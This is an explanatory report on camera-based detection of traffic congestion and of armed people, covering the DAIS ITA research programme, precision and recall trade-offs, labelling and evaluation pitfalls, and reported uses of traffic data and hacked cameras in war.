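# Machine detection of traffic congestion and armed people in defence and public safety, and the explanations it requires

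## The two detection tasks and the terms needed to follow them

Machine detection of traffic congestion and of armed people uses image-recognition software to watch camera pictures and alert somebody when a road has filled up or a person in view seems to be carrying a weapon. Road authorities, police forces, security teams and armies are interested in it largely because they have more cameras than their staff can watch. The two tasks are set up in much the same way, with a camera, a model trained on labelled pictures, and a person who receives the alert. But a traffic controller responds to an alert by changing some signal timings, whereas a police officer or soldier may point a gun at someone.

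### Who receives the alert

London had a working congestion service of this kind by 2009. Evans (2009), who headed a technology group at Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, described it in *IRID technology*. The system analysed video from existing traffic cameras at 20 places known for queues and sent an alert to a controller's desktop when stationary vehicles built up. Without it, controllers had to search more than 1,200 cameras for problems. A controller who received an alert could retime the traffic signals or bring in a prepared traffic plan. When a goods vehicle blocked a central London road, the alert came within 30 seconds, and staff called the emergency services and began dealing with the queue behind it. In one of the first months, the system detected more than 60 incidents before operators, police or the public did. Evans gave no figure for false alerts,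 so we can't tell how much of the controllers' time the system wasted.

The case for weapon alerts also starts from a shortage of people to watch the cameras. *DeepGun* (2025), a paper on a firearm detector, describes operators who must watch several screens at once and security teams who respond too late to stop an attack. The alert goes to a guard, a police control room or a military unit. The guard may lock the doors and call the police, the police may arrive expecting a gunman, and a soldier may see the person in the picture as a target.

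### What the errors cost

Either system can report something that is not there, which is a false alarm, or fail to report something that is there.

A controller can dismiss a false congestion alarm in a few seconds by looking at the picture and seeing a clear road. If nobody looks, some drivers wait at a badly timed red light. A missed jam grows until a driver or a bus company reports it. These errors usually delay many people by a few minutes each, but a miss can also delay an ambulance if, for example, a lorry is blocking the carriageway and its driver is injured.

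In weapon detection, both kinds of error can do serious harm. After a miss, an attack may begin without warning. A false alarm can send armed people who expect a gunman towards someone holding an umbrella, and that person bears almost all of the harm and may be killed. Checking an alert therefore matters more than it does in traffic monitoring, but there is less time for it. A queue of cars stays put for minutes, so the controller can take a second look without much harm from the delay. A handgun may be in view for only a second or two, and a guard who waits for a better picture loses the early warning the system was bought to provide.

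### Classifiers, detectors and scores

These tasks use two kinds of model. An image classifier assigns one label to a whole image, such as "congestion" or "no congestion". An object detector draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a label and a score. If six people stand on a station platform and a classifier outputs "armed person", the guard still has to work out which of the six it is, whereas a detector draws a box around one of them. For traffic, the choice is less obvious. A controller may want only one label for the whole image, whereas a detector gives a vehicle count, and somebody must decide how many vehicles make a jam. Nottle, Harborne and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed Opportunistic Sensing and Fusion for Traffic Congestion Detection*, tried both on images from London cameras and turned to a detector because the classifier, built to name a single object,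 performed badly when vehicles overlapped.

Both kinds of model compute a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each label. This score often differs from the probability that the label is correct, so a label with a score of 0.8 may not have an 80% chance of being right. The people who run the system choose a threshold, and the system reports a detection only when the confidence score is above it.

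Two fractions describe how well the system does at a given threshold:

- Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct: correct reports divided by all reports.
- Recall is the share of real cases that the system reports: correct reports divided by all real cases.

Suppose a system examines 1,000 images, each showing one person, and 20 of those people are armed. The counts below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

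| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Armed people reported | 12 | 18 |
| Armed people missed | 8 | 2 |
| False alarms | 3 | 30 |
| Unarmed people, no report | 977 | 950 |
| Precision | 12/15 = 80% | 18/48 = 37.5% |
| Recall | 12/20 = 60% | 18/20 = 90% |

Lowering the threshold finds six more armed people and adds 27 false alarms, or four and a half for each extra find. This is an improvement only if one miss does more harm than four and a half false alarms. If the same table described traffic jams, the choice would be easy, since a controller will readily check four or five clear roads to catch one more blocked one. For weapons, a missed gunman must be weighed against four or five armed responses to people who have done nothing. There is no agreed way to weigh these harms, but whoever sets the threshold has chosen a weighting, perhaps without noticing.

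Lowering the threshold can never reduce recall, because the system still reports every case it reported before. Precision usually falls, but it rises if the newly reported cases are correct more often than the earlier ones.

Accuracy, the share of all images that the system gets right, is a poor measure of performance here. The system is right on 989 of 1,000 images at a threshold of 0.8 and on 968 at 0.5. A system that never reported anything would be right on 980, more than at the 0.5 threshold, but would find no weapons. Armed people will also be far rarer on most cameras than the 20 in 1,000 used here, and precision drops further as they become rarer.

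Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better model. The car detector that Nottle and colleagues ran on London pictures had high precision and low recall, meaning that most of the things it marked as cars were cars, but it missed many. They proposed training it further on images from the London cameras.

### What a correct detection leaves open

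Precision and recall measure how well a system detects its targets, not whether anyone understands what the detections mean. The usual way to describe this difference comes from Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied how pilots and other operators keep track of their surroundings. She divided situational awareness into three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant elements of a scene, comprehension is working out what they mean together, and projection is anticipating what will happen next. According to *Physiological sensing for situational awareness*, a 2026 review, this has become the dominant model in fields from aviation and military operations to healthcare.

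On the traffic task, perception is seeing that vehicles are standing still on a stretch of road. Nottle and colleagues express the higher levels as questions about why a corner is congested and whether the congestion will spread. A crash, a football match and an ordinary Friday evening can all produce the same picture. Labelling the scene "congestion" already involves a little comprehension, because it means interpreting the standing vehicles as a problem. Still, a controller can act usefully on perception alone. Retiming the signals helps in many cases whatever the cause, and the controller can reverse it if it turns out to be the wrong measure.

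On the weapon task, perception is seeing that a person is holding a gun. Comprehension is knowing whether that person is an attacker, a plain-clothes officer, a friendly soldier or a farmer, and projection is judging whether he or she is about to shoot. The gun may look the same in every case. The 2026 review describes operators in visually demanding work who must find possible targets, sort friends from enemies and assess the threat under time pressure. An object detector does only the first of these jobs. A perfect congestion detector would do most of what the controller needs, but even with perfect precision and recall, a weapon detector would still leave the operator to make the judgement on which any use of force depends.

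### DAIS ITA and its traffic cameras

Much of the research on turning detections into understanding, and on explaining those detections, came from one military programme, the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA), which ran from 2016 to 2021. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence, through its Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, sponsored the programme, and IBM led the consortium of universities and companies that did the research with them. *Army lab announces new alliance with UK Ministry of Defence* (Brady, 2016) lists Cardiff University, the University of California at Los Angeles, Airbus and BAE Systems among the partners. Cardiff University's *International alliance on distributed analytics via artificial intelligence and machine learning* gives the planned funding as up to $80 million over ten years,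 but the programme lasted five. It employed about 70 academics and research staff, funded about 36 doctoral students and produced 494 external publications. This was basic research with early-stage demonstrators, so its papers are evidence of what researchers could build and what they thought soldiers would need, but not of what soldiers used.

The programme studied coalition situational understanding, in which allied forces that pool sensors and analysis share a grasp of what is happening and what may follow. Preece, Cerutti and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Computing for Coalition Situational Understanding*, based this idea on British military doctrine, in which situational awareness plus analysis gives comprehension, and comprehension plus judgement gives understanding. Such understanding includes foresight, which puts it close to Endsley's third level. They classed detecting and locating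 vehicles or buildings as a low level of understanding, and determining threats or intent as a high level. They argued that the high level requires explicit models of the world and reasoning over them, as well as image recognition.

In a coalition, each partner owns its sensors and software and limits what the others may see, so an officer may have to act on a detection from an ally's model that she has never used before. Preece and colleagues particularly wanted a system for such users to be interpretable, meaning that it can generate explanations for its output, and "tellable", meaning that a user can change its reasoning by giving it a fact it lacks. For example, a traffic controller could tell it that a road is shut for a marathon.

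Nottle and colleagues gave two reasons for turning to traffic. The first was that security and operational concerns make military data hard to acquire. The second was that no single body holds all the data relevant to a traffic jam in London. TfL and the police have separate cameras, the weather office has forecasts, and members of the public post what they see. Information in a military coalition is also spread among several owners, who have their own reasons for sharing or withholding it. TfL's public feed sometimes shows a static holding image in place of the camera's view, which the researchers compared to an ally withholding data during a sensitive operation.

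London traffic is only a partial stand-in for a military setting. In *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, Preece and Cerutti (2019) expected armies fighting in cities to use civilian security cameras, so the images may be similar. They also listed what makes military settings hard for AI: situations that change quickly, little real training data, noisy and incomplete inputs, and opponents who try to deceive the algorithms. London traffic also changes quickly and gives noisy inputs, but it was chosen because data is plentiful, and drivers do not try to deceive the algorithms. The stakes are also lower, so a result about how readily people accept a congestion report may not apply to a report that could get someone killed.

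DAIS ITA researchers also studied images of armed people. In *Developing the sensitivity of LIME for better machine learning explanation*, Lee, Braines and colleagues (2019) trained a simple neural network on two classes of images, "gun-wielder" and "non-wielder", to examine how stable one explanation method was over repeated runs. Their model was an image classifier, so it labelled the whole picture without drawing a box around the gun. The class names describe only what is visible, so "gun-wielder" also covers a police officer with a drawn pistol.

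A year later Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding*, presented a map display that shows users events picked up by the coalition's sensors. In one example, a shooting in a city, the system explains its detection by highlighting the person firing in red on the video, but not a passer-by. Coloured circles on the map show how strongly the system supports the belief that something significant is happening, from red for strong support to blue for an event of no significance. The platform had been used in two demonstrations with sensor data from live exercises, but experiments on whether such explanations help the people who see them had yet to be run.

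The programme's researchers gave more than one reason for wanting explanations. Tomsett, Widdicombe and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Why the Failure?* that interpretability is necessary because military decision-makers must be able to justify their decisions. Preece and Cerutti wanted explanations to support confidence in the system, particularly among decision-makers who have no technical training and may be relying on local sensors they barely know.

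## How traffic congestion is detected from cameras

The DAIS researchers who worked on London traffic published their labelling rule, failed attempts and error counts, so we can trace a congestion report from the camera to the controller. The work began in 2017 and its models are long out of date, but the problems the team met, such as blurred pictures and cars hidden behind other cars, remain.

### The pictures and their labels

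In February 2017, Nottle and colleagues began collecting data from Transport for London's public feed. About 1,000 cameras each supplied a still image and a ten-second video clip every five minutes. The team collected roughly 40 GB a day: about 33 GB of video, 5 GB of stills and 750 MB of other data, such as bus positions and air quality. The stills measure 352 by 288 pixels, about a twentieth of the pixels in a high-definition video frame, so distant cars look small and blurred.

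A model learns to recognise congestion from images that people have labelled. The team built a web page that showed people camera images in random order, and they labelled each one by pressing a key for "congestion", "no congestion", "don't know" or "broken image". The team defined congestion as "a line of traffic that would cause you to slow or stop", because people from big cities and the countryside have different ideas of a busy road. It also encouraged labellers to use clues such as the gaps between vehicles and the presence of traffic lights.

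Such a label is partly fact and partly judgement. The number of vehicles on a stretch of road and their speed are facts, but a still image doesn't show speed, so the labeller has to infer it from the gaps between vehicles. She must then decide whether she would have to slow down if she were driving there. Ten cars waiting at a red light meet the definition, because anyone joining the line would have to stop, yet a controller may see only a junction working normally. Somebody on the spot could find out whether a person is holding a gun, even when the picture is too poor to show it, but visiting the road would not settle a borderline congestion label unless people had already agreed on the speed or queue length that counts as congestion.

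The team's next paper made some allowance for this. Harborne, Willis and colleagues, in *Integrating Learning and Reasoning Services for Explainable Information Fusion*, had 12 people label images from five locations over 24 hours, which gave 3,967 usable pictures. Going by the most common label for each picture, 43% were congested. For training, the researchers replaced the yes-or-no answer with a "soft" label between 0 and 1. If *c* people chose "congested", *n* chose "uncongested" and *u* chose "unknown", the soft label for congestion is

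(*c* + *u* + 1) / (*c* + *n* + 2*u* + 2).

Two votes for "congested" and no others give a label of 3/4. "Unknown" votes move the label towards one half, so adding two lowers it to 5/8. A single vote for "congested" gives only 2/3, because one opinion is weak evidence. The formula uses disagreement as information about the picture, which suits congestion because it comes in degrees. It can't correct a mistake that all the labellers share, such as taking dense but fast-moving traffic for a queue.

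### Finding cars and measuring their movement

Nottle and colleagues first adapted VGG-16, an image classifier trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, to look for several objects in one picture. The results were poor, so they trained it for segmentation, which labels every pixel. Segmentation could in principle show how much of the road vehicles cover, but the predictions did not improve and the output gave no clear vehicle count. The researchers attributed the poor results to the mismatch between the training photographs and London's camera images, and to small vehicles, dense traffic and frequent overlaps.

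They then tried Faster R-CNN, an object detector that first finds regions likely to contain an object and then labels each one. It had high precision but low recall. It was trained on PASCAL VOC, a public set of photographs of common objects, so it could label part of a London street as a cat or a television screen. The team planned to remove such labels.

Detecting congestion requires measuring movement as well as counting cars, since traffic on a full road may be moving well. To measure movement, the researchers used optical flow, a method that tracks how patches of the picture shift between successive video frames. It produces a set of moving blobs, each of which could be a car, a pedestrian, a bird or a piece of litter. The detector can identify cars but can't tell whether they are moving. So the system used both, running optical flow on every frame and the detector, which takes more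 computation, only occasionally (every 30 frames in the later version). When the detector found a car where there was a moving blob, the system recorded a moving car.

### A worked example

Harborne and colleagues turned these measurements into a congestion report with a simple rule. It takes the average speed *v* of the detected cars, measured in pixels, and the road's speed limit *s*, and computes

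*f* = tanh(*v* × tanh(0.08 × *s*)).

The function tanh maps any positive number to a value between 0 and 1. If *f* is 0.4 or less, the system reports congestion. The researchers chose the constants 0.08 and 0.4 after observing traffic at various locations.

Suppose a camera overlooks a road with a 30 mph limit. Twenty cars stand in a queue into town, and four drive freely the other way at 2 pixels per frame. The queuing cars are bumper to bumper and partly hide one another, so a detector with low recall is likely to miss many of them. The four moving cars are easier to detect because they have space around them. This example uses invented numbers with the published rule.

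| | Detector finds every car | Detector misses most of the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Queuing cars found | 20 | 6 |
| Moving cars found | 4 | 4 |
| Vehicle count | 24 | 10 |
| Average speed, pixels per frame | 8/24 = 0.33 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| *f* | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Report | congested | not congested |

In the right-hand column every box is correct, so the detector's precision is 100%. Its recall is only 10/24, or 42%, and the cars it missed were part of the jam. The vehicle count falls and the average speed rises, so the road appears clear. Optical flow can't correct this, because a car that stands still for the whole clip produces no moving blob. Averaging each direction separately would help, since the six queuing cars the detector found have a speed of zero. If the detector missed the whole queue, there would be no speeds to average on that side.

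Another weakness of the rule is that the speed limit hardly affects the result, although the researchers describe the rule as comparing speed with the limit. Speeds are in pixels per frame and limits are in miles per hour, so the cut-off is 0.43 pixels per frame on a 30 mph road and 0.46 on a 20 mph road. The rule therefore applies nearly the same pixel speed everywhere, even though a distant car crosses fewer pixels per frame than a near one driving just as fast.

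### How well the two London systems did

In 733 video clips, the rule found 283 of the 334 congested cases and raised 91 false alarms. Its precision was therefore 76% and its recall 85%, slightly below the 79% and 87% that Harborne and colleagues state in their text. Some of these errors may come from the labels. People labelled still frames, and the researchers combined those labels into one per clip, so the rule could be marked wrong when traffic looked jammed in a still but was moving.

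The same paper describes an image classifier that did much better without counting any cars. A network called GoogLeNet, trained beforehand on everyday photographs, turned each picture into a list of visual features, and a small second network learned from the London labels to turn those features into a congestion rating. It reached 98% precision and 96% recall. The model learned only to tell congested pictures from uncongested ones, not to name the objects in a street, which VGG-16 had failed to do. *A Deep Convolutional Network for Traffic Congestion Classification* (Willis, Harborne and colleagues, 2017) reports over 95% accuracy both for this design and for a network trained from scratch. Many of the errors were on borderline pictures that people also found hard to classify.

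These scores probably overstate how well the classifier works. The researchers split the pictures at random, with 80% for training and 10% for the final test, but all were taken at the same five places on the same day. A test picture could therefore show almost the same scene as a training picture taken five minutes earlier. The published error counts also add up to 3,986 cases. A tenth of the labelled images would be about 400, or just over 7,000 after the researchers had cut each image into overlapping and mirrored pieces. The total is much closer to the size of the whole labelled set, so the scores may include pictures used to train the network. Harborne and colleagues said that they would test a production system more thoroughly. This experiment did not measure how well the model works on cameras that were not in its training data, which is what matters for a city with 1,000 cameras.

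### The four layers and tellability

Nottle and colleagues designed an architecture of four layers to hold these parts together when several organisations own them.

- The data sources layer contains the cameras, bus feeds and other sensors.
- The information processing layer turns raw data into first results, such as a car at a certain place in a picture. It stores the uncertainty of each result alongside it, so that later steps can allow for it.
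- The knowledge representation layer combines results and relates them to what is known about the area.
- The decision support layer is the user's own screen, where she sees the reports and can ask for the reasons behind them.

Information mostly flows upwards through these layers, but tellability, the user's means of correcting the system, sends information back down. A fact she adds can change how strongly the third layer counts a piece of evidence towards a conclusion. She can also change a detector's settings, replace the detector, or point the system to a new source of data. For example, a controller who knows that a tree half hides a camera's view could have the system rely on bus speeds for that street.

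This works only if she notices the error. A false congestion report draws her attention to the road, where she can see the mistake and correct it, but she has no reason to look when the system misses a jam. Harborne and colleagues partly addressed this by running the classifier and the speed rule side by side. In the worked example, the classifier might well report a jam while the rule reported free-flowing traffic, and the system could refer the disagreement to a person. If both missed the jam, the system would not alert anyone. Nottle and colleagues presented tellability as part of a design and had not yet run experiments on the whole architecture.

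The architecture was also meant to forecast traffic. Nottle and colleagues were exploring two methods that learn from sequences, LSTM (long short-term memory) and HTM (hierarchical temporal memory), partly so that one could take over if a partner withdrew the other. Harborne, Raghavendra and colleagues, in *Reasoning and Learning Services for Coalition Situational Understanding*, later predicted a road's speed from its current speed, the speeds on connecting roads and the expected weather. A regression tree, which makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions, was 89% accurate. An LSTM was slightly more accurate but much harder to interpret. Both did poorly in severe weather, when a controller or an officer planning a route would most want a forecast. There was little data for such conditions, but models trained specially for them reduced the error by 33%.

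### Congestion detection in 2025 and 2026

Harborne, Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledged that congestion detection could already be called a solved problem, because Google Maps showed live traffic. Google measures congestion mainly from the location and speed of phones, which avoids the problem of cars hidden from a camera's view. Cameras are still useful for seeing why traffic has stopped, and in places where few drivers carry a phone that shares its location.

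Recent camera research uses vision-language models, which can answer written questions about an image, to try to identify the cause of a traffic jam as well as detect it. A controller would respond differently to a jam caused by roadworks than to one caused by a crash. *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025) argues that most earlier congestion models need frequent retraining and struggle to tell a slowdown at roadworks from other kinds of jam. Its system has a large general model, such as GPT-4o, write detailed step-by-step prompts for three tasks: classifying the weather, judging how wet the road is and detecting congestion.

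*Ordinal Scale Traffic Congestion Classification with Multi-Modal Vision-Language and Motion Analysis* (2025) describes a system that still uses vehicle counts and motion to place a scene on an ordered scale of congestion levels. The counts come from the YOLO object detector, and the motion measure uses MOG2, a method for separating moving objects from the background that Harborne and colleagues also used. The system combines these with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a written description. CLIP needs only a written description of each level, so the system needs no retraining for a new road. An ordered scale suits congestion better than a yes-or-no label, but it makes the scores hard to compare with the 98% and 96% from London because each scene has more possible wrong labels. A buyer would still have to test the system on local cameras against a local definition of a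 jam.

Work on traffic accidents shows that low frame rates and low resolution make these models less reliable. Entrants in the 2026 ACCIDENT competition had to identify when and where a collision happened and what type it was, without any labelled real video for training. *Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Detection via a Coarse-to-Fine VLM-Tracking Pipeline* (2026) reports that giving a vision-language model the whole clip at once failed on all three questions. A collision lasts roughly 100 to 500 milliseconds in a 30-second clip. At four frames per second, a model receives one frame every 250 milliseconds, so a 100-millisecond collision has only a 40% chance of appearing in any frame. Even with the right frame, the low resolution made the estimated position unreliable.

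*Multi-Stage VLM Pipeline for Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Understanding* (2026) describes the winning entry, which asked the same model three questions. The model first scanned the whole clip for a rough answer, then examined more frames around the likely moment, and finally located the impact in a single frame. Congestion is easier to detect in one way, because a jam lasts for minutes and almost any frame will show it. But the vehicles are just as small and the video is just as compressed, so a newer model may still miss part of a distant queue.

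### Traffic as a sign of military movement

On 22 February 2022 a student at the Middlebury Institute in California found a Russian military unit in a satellite radar image. Its vehicles stood in formation beside a highway near Belgorod, close to the Ukrainian border, and did not seem to be setting up camp. In *The day Middlebury graduate students detected the start of the Russia-Ukraine war*, White (2022) recalls tracing a TikTok video that showed many armoured vehicles in the same unit. The following afternoon another student, John Ford, checked Google Maps to see whether the army was disrupting traffic. It was about 3 a.m. in Ukraine, and the map showed a traffic jam exactly where the unit had been. Jeffrey Lewis, the professor who worked with the students, tweeted that someone was on the move. About an hour later President Putin announced the invasion.

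In *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*, Lewis told Vice that the jam meant something only because the group already knew about the armoured unit. He thought the signal almost certainly came from civilians who couldn't get onto the road rather than from soldiers' phones. The group could infer from the slow-moving phones that something was blocking the road, and the satellite image suggested what it was. Without that image, a crash or roadworks could also have explained a night-time jam. Neither account reports how many jams appeared near Russian units on nights when nothing happened, so we don't know how often this sign would have misled the group.

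A jam on the map can also be entirely false. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 second-hand smartphones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on the streets where he walked. Weckert (2020), in *Google Maps Hacks*, says the trick could turn a green street red and divert drivers. According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020), each phone had its own SIM card and was running Maps navigation, and the jam did not appear if the cart stood still. Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps* adds that it vanished when another vehicle using Maps drove past. Weckert got the idea from a May Day demonstration in Berlin, when the app showed the crowd as a jam, so the error can also happen when nobody intends to deceive.

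Ordinary drivers soon correct the map on a busy street, but there may be nobody to correct it on an empty road at 3 a.m., and an army could imitate a moving column there with a few carts of phones. Lewis's group had a radar image and a video to check the map against, which is much better evidence than the red line alone.

Four days after the Belgorod jam, Google confirmed that it had switched off the live traffic layer for Ukraine for users everywhere, along with information on how busy shops and restaurants were. Google said it did this for the safety of local communities, after consulting regional authorities (Reuters, *Google temporarily disables Google Maps live traffic data in Ukraine*, 2022). Drivers could still get traffic data while using turn-by-turn navigation, according to Engadget's *Google disables Maps live traffic in Ukraine following Russian invasion*. The change made it harder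 to watch the whole country from a desk while keeping some of the benefit for drivers. It would not have hidden the jam Ford found, which was on the Russian side of the border.

### Traffic cameras in war

Cameras give an enemy more detail than a traffic map does. In May 2025 security agencies from 11 countries described a campaign by unit 26165 of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. Their joint advisory, NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), says the unit likely used private cameras near border crossings, military sites and railway stations to track supplies entering Ukraine. It also used municipal traffic cameras, which it could view through legitimate public services. In a sample of more than 10,000 cameras that the unit tried to access, 81% of the attempts were in Ukraine and 9.9% in Romania. These figures count attempts, so the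 number of cameras the unit watched may be much smaller. Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV (2025), thought the aim may have been to enable sabotage and military attacks.

The best-known case is the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in an air strike on 28 February 2026. A senior Israeli defence official told NPR that Israel had located him by hacking traffic cameras in Tehran (*Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war*, 2026). Two anonymous sources, an intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation, also told Kang and Mednick that hacked street cameras were used (*Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, 2026). Both said that at least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership compound. The person briefed on the operation said that almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras had been hacked for years and their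 data sent to servers in Israel, and that algorithms helped establish people's addresses, their routes to work and who protected them.

All these sources are anonymous, and the Israeli prime minister's office did not respond to the reporters. NPR had not confirmed a *Financial Times* report that Israel had combined the footage with billions of other pieces of data to build a bank of targets. The claim that hacked cameras played a part is therefore well supported, but it is less certain how much the image analysis contributed. Amit Assa, a former Israeli domestic security official, told Kang and Mednick that such operations also draw on undercover agents and bugged conversations. He said cameras matter because they let officers confirm a person's identity before deciding whether to strike.

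## How a person carrying a weapon is detected in an image

A weapon detector usually has to find a single object, perhaps ten pixels long and half covered by a hand, whereas a traffic system can miss several cars in a queue and still report a jam. The weapon detector fails mainly because the object is so small in the image and because its training pictures look unlike the ones its camera takes.

### How many pixels a weapon fills

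A camera with a 90-degree view covers a width of 2 × *d* × tan 45° at a distance *d*, which is 40 m at 20 m. If its pictures are 1,920 pixels wide, each metre gets 48 pixels, and a 20 cm handgun seen from the side spans about 10. Many detectors shrink each frame to a width of 640 pixels to save computing time, which leaves about 3 pixels for the handgun. The table repeats the calculation for other distances and for a 90 cm rifle.

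| Distance | Handgun, full frame | Handgun, shrunk frame | Rifle, full frame | Rifle, shrunk frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 38 pixels | 13 | 173 | 58 |
| 10 m | 19 | 6 | 86 | 29 |
| 20 m | 10 | 3 | 43 | 14 |
| 40 m | 5 | 2 | 22 | 7 |

These figures assume that the whole weapon is visible from the side. Someone who points a gun at the camera shows only its narrow front, and a hand hides the grip. A lens with a narrower view gives the weapon more pixels but covers less width. At 30 degrees, the same camera covers 10.7 m at a distance of 20 m and gives the handgun 36 pixels, but the owner needs about four cameras to watch the original width.

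Rifles are easier to detect than handguns because they are more than four times as long and stick out beyond the hands. For *Real-time gun detection in CCTV* (2020), Salazar González, Zaccaro and colleagues staged an attack at the University of Seville and drew boxes around the weapons in the university's security camera footage. About 15% of the handgun boxes were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 4% of the rifle boxes. Yellapragada, Li and colleagues concentrated on handguns in *CCTV-Gun* (2023), a collection of camera images for testing detectors, because US figures from 1995 showed that handguns were the most common guns in gun crime.

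### From the frame to the alert

A full system passes each frame through six steps.

| Step | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Find people | The whole frame | A box and a confidence score for each person |
| Estimate pose | The picture of each person | The positions of the joints |
| Search for a weapon | Close-ups of the hands, or of the area around the body | "Weapon" or "no weapon", with a score |
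| Link weapon to person | Boxes for weapons and people | Pairs of a weapon and its holder |
| Compare frames | Results from successive frames | Detections that persist |
| Send the alert | A persistent detection | A picture, place and time on somebody's screen |

The simplest systems leave out most of this and run a weapon detector over the whole frame. Finding people first prevents a gun-shaped shadow on a wall from raising an alarm, but if the first step misses a person, the later steps never search that person's hands. *Concealed Weapon Detection Using Thermal Cameras* describes a compromise. Its system ignores handguns outside the area of any detected person, but if it finds a handgun and no people, it raises the alarm in case the person detector has failed.

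*Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that finds people, locates their hands, and checks each hand for a handgun. The program OpenPose estimates the position of 25 points on each body, such as the neck, elbows and wrists, and gives each point a confidence score. The system uses the elbow and wrist to estimate where each hand is and draws a box there. If a person's two hand boxes overlap, as they do in a two-handed grip, it treats them as one. It then resizes each hand image to 256 by 256 pixels, and a neural network labels the image "handgun" or "no handgun".

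If the system crops the hand from the full-size frame, a handgun 20 m away keeps its 10 pixels instead of dropping to 3, although enlarging the crop adds no detail. If another person hides the elbow, the system may misplace the box around the hand or discard it. To find a holstered pistol or a rifle slung over a shoulder, the system must also search around the body.

The researchers also built a version whose network receives a stick figure of the person as well as the hand. They measured each joint's position from the neck and divided it by the distance from the neck to the lower spine, so the figure stays the same size however far away the person stands. They compared the two versions at a threshold of 0.5.

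| Test pictures | Hand only: precision and recall | Hand and pose: precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting practice on YouTube | 97%, 74% | 92%, 84% |
| The same pictures, darkened | 98%, 66% | 89%, 76% |
| Staged crimes from another data set | 97%, 20% | 90%, 34% |

Pose helps the system find handguns that are blurred or almost hidden by the hand. It also causes more false detections, because someone holding another object in a shooting stance looks more like a gunman. The benefit is probably smaller for a robber with a pistol at his hip than for people at a shooting range. More than a quarter of the training pictures came from the same 12 YouTube videos as the first set of test pictures. The bottom row is therefore a better guide to how the system would perform at a new site. In that row, the better version missed two out of three handguns.

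*Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) reports that models designed to recognise actions in video do poorly at finding guns, even though they can use movement. Its method first labels a whole video as "gun" or "no gun", then runs an object detector on the "gun" videos to locate the weapon. This saves computing, but the detector never examines a video wrongly labelled "no gun".

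A system that searches the whole frame must still work out who is holding the weapon. It could choose the person whose box contains the gun, but in a crowd the boxes overlap and the police may go to the wrong person. Another method pairs every person with every handgun and trains a network to label each pair "carrying handgun" or "not carrying handgun". When Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues tested this method on the YouTube pictures, it had 85% precision and 45% recall, compared with 79% and 60% for the object detector YOLOv3. Pairing can discard a false detection, but it can't recover a handgun that the detector missed. Yellapragada and colleagues recorded who was holding each handgun in their pictures so that others could train models to match handguns to their holders.

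### Waiting for several frames

A blur in a single frame can look like a gun, so many systems wait until they detect one in several frames. The system in Olmos, Tabik and Herrera's *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017) raised an alarm only after five successive detections. The researchers tested it on 30 scenes from seven videos, six of which were film clips. The alarm went off in 27 scenes, although the detector found only 46% of the pistols visible in individual frames of those videos (889 of 1,923). The researchers had picked scenes in which the pistol was clearly visible, so the 27 out of 30 is a result for easy cases.

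They reported an average time to an alarm of 0.2 seconds, the length of five frames in video at 25 frames per second. Their computer needed 0.19 seconds to process one 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image, so a live alarm that needs five frames of that size would take about a second. That is still fast enough to be useful, but a handgun may be in view for little more than a second.

A detector with a recall of 46% would find the pistol in five consecutive frames only 2% of the time if misses were independent from one frame to the next. It does much better because a pistol that is easy to see in one frame is usually easy to see in the next. False detections persist for the same reason. Requiring a detection in five consecutive frames removes errors caused by a momentary blur, but an umbrella held at certain angles may look like a gun in all five.

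*MULTICAST* (2021) uses several levels of confirmation and an LSTM, the kind of sequence-learning network the DAIS researchers used to forecast traffic. In *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* (2021), a small model inside the camera finds a possible gun and sends the cropped picture to a server, where a larger model checks it before the alert goes out. Sending only the crop saves network capacity, but the person who receives the alert needs a wider picture, because a close-up of a gun doesn't show who is holding it or what is happening around them.

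### How researchers score a detector

Researchers first decide whether each box that a detector draws counts as correct. They usually compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the drawn box *A* and the true box *B* overlap, divided by the area that the two cover together:

IoU = area(*A* ∩ *B*) / area(*A* ∪ *B*).

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A common rule accepts a detection if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Suppose a handgun fills a box of 10 by 10 pixels, and the detector draws a box of the same size 3 pixels too far right and 3 pixels too low. The boxes overlap by 49 pixels and together cover 151, so the IoU is 49/151, or 0.32. This counts as both a missed gun and a false detection, although a guard looking at the detector's box would see the gun. The same 3-pixel error on a car of 100 by 100 pixels gives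 an IoU of 0.89. Detectors therefore score poorly on small weapons partly because the same pixel error lowers IoU more for a small box.

Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues avoided this by dividing the overlap by the area of the smaller box. Their system draws boxes around hands, which are larger than the handguns inside them. A 10-by-10-pixel handgun inside a 30-by-30-pixel hand box has an IoU of only 0.11 but scores 1 on their measure. The measure is reasonable for finding an armed person, but it makes their results look better than results scored with IoU.

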